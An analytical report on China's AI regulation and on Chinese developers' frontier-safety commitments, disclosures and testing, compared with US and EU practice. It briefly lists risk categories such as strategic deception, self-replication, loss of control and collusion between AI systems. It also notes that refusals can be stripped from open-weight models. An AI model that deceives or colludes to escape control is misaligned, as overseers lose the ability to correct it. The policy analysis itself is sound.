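### New rules for companions, warnings about agents

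Chinese regulators can write AI rules, so a general inability to do so does not explain the slow progress on frontier risks. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for continuing emotional interaction. It issued the final version with four other agencies on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* compares the two texts. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use companion services. Regulators softened the provision on emergencies such as talk of suicide. The draft required a human to take over the conversation, whereas the final rules call for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

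Chinese authorities have issued many warnings and guides about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, but fewer requirements. When the agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, the industry ministry, the national cybersecurity emergency center and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings or guidance. TC260 drafted a practice guide covering the software from installation to removal, then published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data or unauthorized use of tools, but the report also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy.

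A less noticed measure from April 2026 may matter more for frontier risks. The industry ministry and nine other institutions now require universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they begin, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. Unlike the CAC's registration, this requirement applies before a product exists. Its effect on frontier risks depends on what reviewers must check for, and CAICT and another standards institute are still planning the standards that would specify this.

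### The AI law that hasn't come

A comprehensive AI law could settle much of this, but China doesn't have one. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 said officials were preparing a draft AI law for the legislature. The 2025 plan referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI." Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, argues that the government is now putting small, targeted rules and amendments to existing laws first. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law and the companion rules fit her description.

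By spring 2026, three groups of scholars had proposed AI laws. One group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants developers to monitor and assess their models for catastrophic loss of control. But two state media articles that April argued against a unified law, one because "conditions are not ripe." On November 3, the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Similar commitments in 2023 and 2024 did not produce a law.

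### Are the export controls a safety measure?

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalog, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export by following the required procedures. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work.

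AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the controls would cover models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not foreign customers who use a model through an API, which connects them to a system the developer still runs. The catalog is still a draft, but an interim registration requirement has applied since October 16.

Leaving out APIs fits one of the government's stated aims, preventing misuse, since a developer can monitor API customers and cut them off. But it fits the aim of keeping valuable technology in China equally well. The draft would ban a model because of the secrets in its training data or the institutions it serves, regardless of whether it could help with a biological attack. Chinese analysts quoted in the Global Times cited national security and the outflow of core technologies, while the commerce ministry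 presented the revision as routine management of technology trade, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The controls are therefore poor evidence of action on frontier risks. They also don't end the publication of Chinese model weights, as AI Safety in China put it in an October headline.

### Strong machinery, missing tests

Observers draw different conclusions from this record. Sheehan holds that China has built an extensive, working regulatory system that it can apply to new risks, and that its non-binding texts often preview later rules. He and Singer compare the framework with the AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

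SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, says a Chinese lab can satisfy every current rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a weapon.

Both are right, because Sheehan describes what the state can do and SemiAnalysis describes what it now requires. The companion rules took effect about seven months after they were drafted, which supports Sheehan on capacity. His point about previews has weaker support. He and Singer cite labeling standards as an early product of the framework, but labels were compulsory 20 months before the first framework appeared. The 2025 security standards are the clearest case of a preparatory text that mentioned frontier risks, and the drafters removed those risks from the standards. However, only 27 months have passed since version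 1.0 of the framework, and regulators took longer than that to go from the first labeling duty to the detailed one.

Adapting the CAC's system to test for dangerous capabilities would also take more than adding questions to its test bank. The current test mostly measures whether a model gives acceptable answers, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model can do when someone gets past its refusals. The difference is greatest for open-weight models. As TC260 notes in version 3.0, users can strip out their safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. A model could get a perfect score on the CAC's test and still be dangerous once its weights are public. Regulators would need a different kind of test and would have to require it before release, but they already have a filing system, experienced staff and the power to hold back a public service.

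### The same test in Europe and the United States

The European Union's rules cover these risks best. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU, so a Chinese lab may have to run tests for European regulators that China does not require.

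California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. The largest developers must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents, but they choose the tests themselves. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

No US federal law generally requires frontier developers to run dangerous-capability evaluations. The government can still intervene in individual cases. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department banned Anthropic's model Fable 5 and later reversed the decision. The government also tests models and publishes the results. In July 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, assessed GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. China's CAICT has usually published test results without naming the models.

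## Do Chinese AI developers keep their safety commitments?

No Chinese rule requires developers to run dangerous-capability evaluations, so much depends on what companies have voluntarily promised. Their main joint promise is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the effort, and CAICT announced the commitments.

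### What the 17 companies promised

The signatories promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to be open about what their frontier models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security. Other promises cover protecting data and infrastructure, and safety measures for open-source projects.

Much of this follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical wording in the two texts and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the organizers had approached others.

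The texts differ most on red lines. Under the Seoul commitments, a company decides in advance which capabilities would be intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese commitments put much less emphasis on this. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show its support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. The promise is also easier to keep without a red line, because a company can release a model despite alarming test results without breaking its word.

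Singer expected the ministry's backing to give the promises extra weight. The same alliance had drawn up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later fed into binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Two years after the 2024 signing, the promises have not fed into similar rules on frontier risks.

The companies restated the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, this time under CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek had signed seven months earlier but did not sign the new version. The omission is notable because signing requires little of a company, but DeepSeek may have objected to the text or just skipped the event.

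### The framework that Z.ai hasn't published

In October 2025, Singer and his colleagues wrote in AI Frontiers that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Very few Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, so this finding doesn't cover all 17 signatories of the Chinese commitments.

One Seoul promise is easy to check because it requires a public document. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out the tests they will run on their most capable models and how they will respond to the results. At least 12 companies worldwide had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

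By mid-2026, two years after Seoul, Z.ai had still not published a framework, the most checkable part of its promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had outside experts grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Using evidence gathered up to June 3, the index found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. The French developer Mistral had no framework either.

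Chinese companies wouldn't have to start from nothing. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that any developer could adapt. It deals with seven kinds of risk:

- cyber offense
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that runs outside human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
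- collusion between AI systems

The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, in the yellow zone, it must strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. Past the red line, it must suspend development, deployment or both. The two organizations tested recent Chinese and foreign models against these lines in 2025 and found some in the yellow zone but none past a red line. Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's evaluation software, for the tests.

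No commercial developer is publicly known to have adopted the framework. One likely reason is that a company that depends on its releases for income gives up much more by agreeing to suspend a model than a state-affiliated laboratory does.

Companies and regulators also seem to be relying on each other. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticize the three Chinese developers for deferring entirely to government guidance. They call this strategy for highly advanced AI "complete passivity." But the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview, summarized in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. If both accounts are right, companies that wait for government instructions on frontier risks may not get them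 soon.

### 857 releases and 31 results

A framework only describes tests, so the next step is to look for results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published the broadest count so far, after searching for safety results for 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai.

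| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| – published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The timing of the other six results is unclear. Another 13 releases fall into neither main group, perhaps because the company disclosed something that SemiAnalysis couldn't match to a particular model. The median delay for late results was 42 days and the longest was 349, according to the Russian security news site SecurityLab.

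A result counted only if it was public, belonged to a specific version of a model, and concerned harmful answers, attempts to get around restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. These criteria are loose for judging work on frontier risks, since a privacy test alone is enough to qualify. Only three of the nine documents available at launch reported tests for cyber or biological capabilities. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper dangerous-capability evaluation.

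Counting all 857 releases makes disclosure look rarer than it is. The total averages about 95 releases per company, far more than the number of distinct flagship models any of them has built. Developers often publish one model in several sizes, with separate versions for chat, coding or images. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and tests only the largest, seven releases count as having no result, even though the company tested the one that is usually the most dangerous.

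A rough calculation suggests that disclosure would be the exception even under deliberately favorable assumptions. If the releases came in families of ten, which is probably too many, there would be about 86 families. If each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, 36% of families would have a published result, and about 10% would have had one at launch.

The count also goes back to 2021, well before the companies made their promises, so 3.6% is not a compliance rate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are a better guide because Chinese companies released almost all of theirs from late 2024 onward. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93% of them, so published results are rare even among newer models.

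None of this proves that the companies failed to test. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that they could have tested privately, and the CAC's registration system requires tests of every public chatbot, though these are unpublished and mostly cover content. Suppose developers test half of their models for dangerous capabilities and publish one in ten of the results. Of every 100 models, 5 would have a published result, and 45 of the other 95 would also have been tested. Learning that a model has no published result would therefore only lower the chance that it was tested from 50% to 47%.

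However, the companies promised openness as well as testing, and the missing results are direct evidence that they haven't been open, even if they ran tests in private. A developer can have good reasons to withhold details of a test of whether its model helps users with pathogens, but it can still say that it ran the test and describe the outcome in general terms, and very few have done so.

### What outside testers have found

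Outsiders can also test the models directly, which is easier with Chinese models than American ones because so many Chinese developers publish their weights. In July 2025 CAICT released safety ratings for 15 models used to write code: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

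Ratings this poor suggest that CAICT is willing to give bad marks, even though it helped to organize the companies' commitments and recruits participants through the same industry alliance. But CAICT usually doesn't name the models, so customers can't avoid those that do badly and outsiders can't check whether developers fixed the problems. For example, according to ChinAI, CAICT reported that an unidentified Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output had tripled under attack.

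Some of the testing also covers other risks. Working with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning produced by DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk." For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and offered certificates. Developers that expect to do well have the most reason to sign up.

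Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform focuses much more directly on frontier risks. It tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* (2025) describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Applying one method to every company addresses a weakness of developers' own reports, which use different tests and are seldom independently checked.

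In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on July 19, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from the change of version, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much more dangerous the models became.

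The platform measures how models behave, not whether their developers kept their promises. Strong safeguards in a model are still decent evidence that its developer worked on them, even if the developer published nothing.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3

Two Chinese developers gave something up for safety in autumn 2026, which is stronger evidence than a signature or a good test score.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, calling it its most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). The company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

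Moonshot made a real but small sacrifice, giving up about a sixth of the score's gain over the older model. The score rose by 48 points instead of the 57.5 it would have risen without the removal. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Some customers will miss the lost skill, since people who defend computer systems use many of the same techniques as attackers. But the model stayed competitive. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 it led the open-weight models on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

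Removing material from the training data suits an open-weight model better than teaching the model to refuse. Users can often strip out refusals with a little extra training, but they would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. However, material on hacking is widely available, and a skilled group could train the model on it. Even unaltered, the model is far better at hacking than the previous Kimi.

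Regulation may have been part of Moonshot's motive. On October 16, China proposed export controls that would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot announced its curbs about a week later. A week is probably too short to filter the data and retrain a model of this size, but the company could have known about the proposal in advance. Whatever its motive, Moonshot measured a dangerous capability, reduced it and published the numbers, which is close to what the 2024 commitments ask for.

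Z.ai accepted a delay by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. Concordia AI noted the staged release on September 10, and people could download the weights by October 22. In a staged release, a developer limits access at first and widens it later, so it keeps control of the model for longer. Even a few weeks' delay is a disadvantage for an open-weight company, because outside programmers can't build on the model until the weights are out and may turn to a rival's.

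The delay made every later copy of the model safer if Z.ai found and corrected problems before publishing the weights, but only postponed the risk if Z.ai changed nothing. Still, Z.ai combined the staged release with the most relevant safety document that SemiAnalysis found at any launch. It evidently improved its conduct without keeping its most visible promise, the safety framework.

### American developers on the same criteria

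SemiAnalysis's count covers 857 releases, all of them Chinese, so it can't show whether American companies do better. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a comparison because its seven reviewers graded American, Chinese and European developers on the same 37 indicators. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Current harms |
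|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

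The three leading American developers disclose far more than any Chinese company in the index. They document how they test for dangerous capabilities, including on versions of a model without trained refusals, and they use outside testers. But xAI, which is also American, scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so the gap isn't simply between countries.

The last column, which covers how models behave on safety benchmarks and whether companies' products have caused harm, depends least on what companies publish. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher there than both Meta and xAI, and the reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark results were stronger than expected. Judging Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud only by their publications would therefore underrate them.

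The index still favors companies that publish. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce the bias. It also sent companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Z.ai and four American developers answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The index doesn't grade Moonshot or ByteDance, and its evidence predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and ByteDance's new safety department.

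The leading American developers also have large gaps. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after broad use within the company.

The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta pledged to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines, a promise their Chinese counterparts never made. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped their pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Outsiders could see these changes because the pledges were in published frameworks. Z.ai and DeepSeek have no public framework that would let outsiders notice if either company lowered its internal safety standards.
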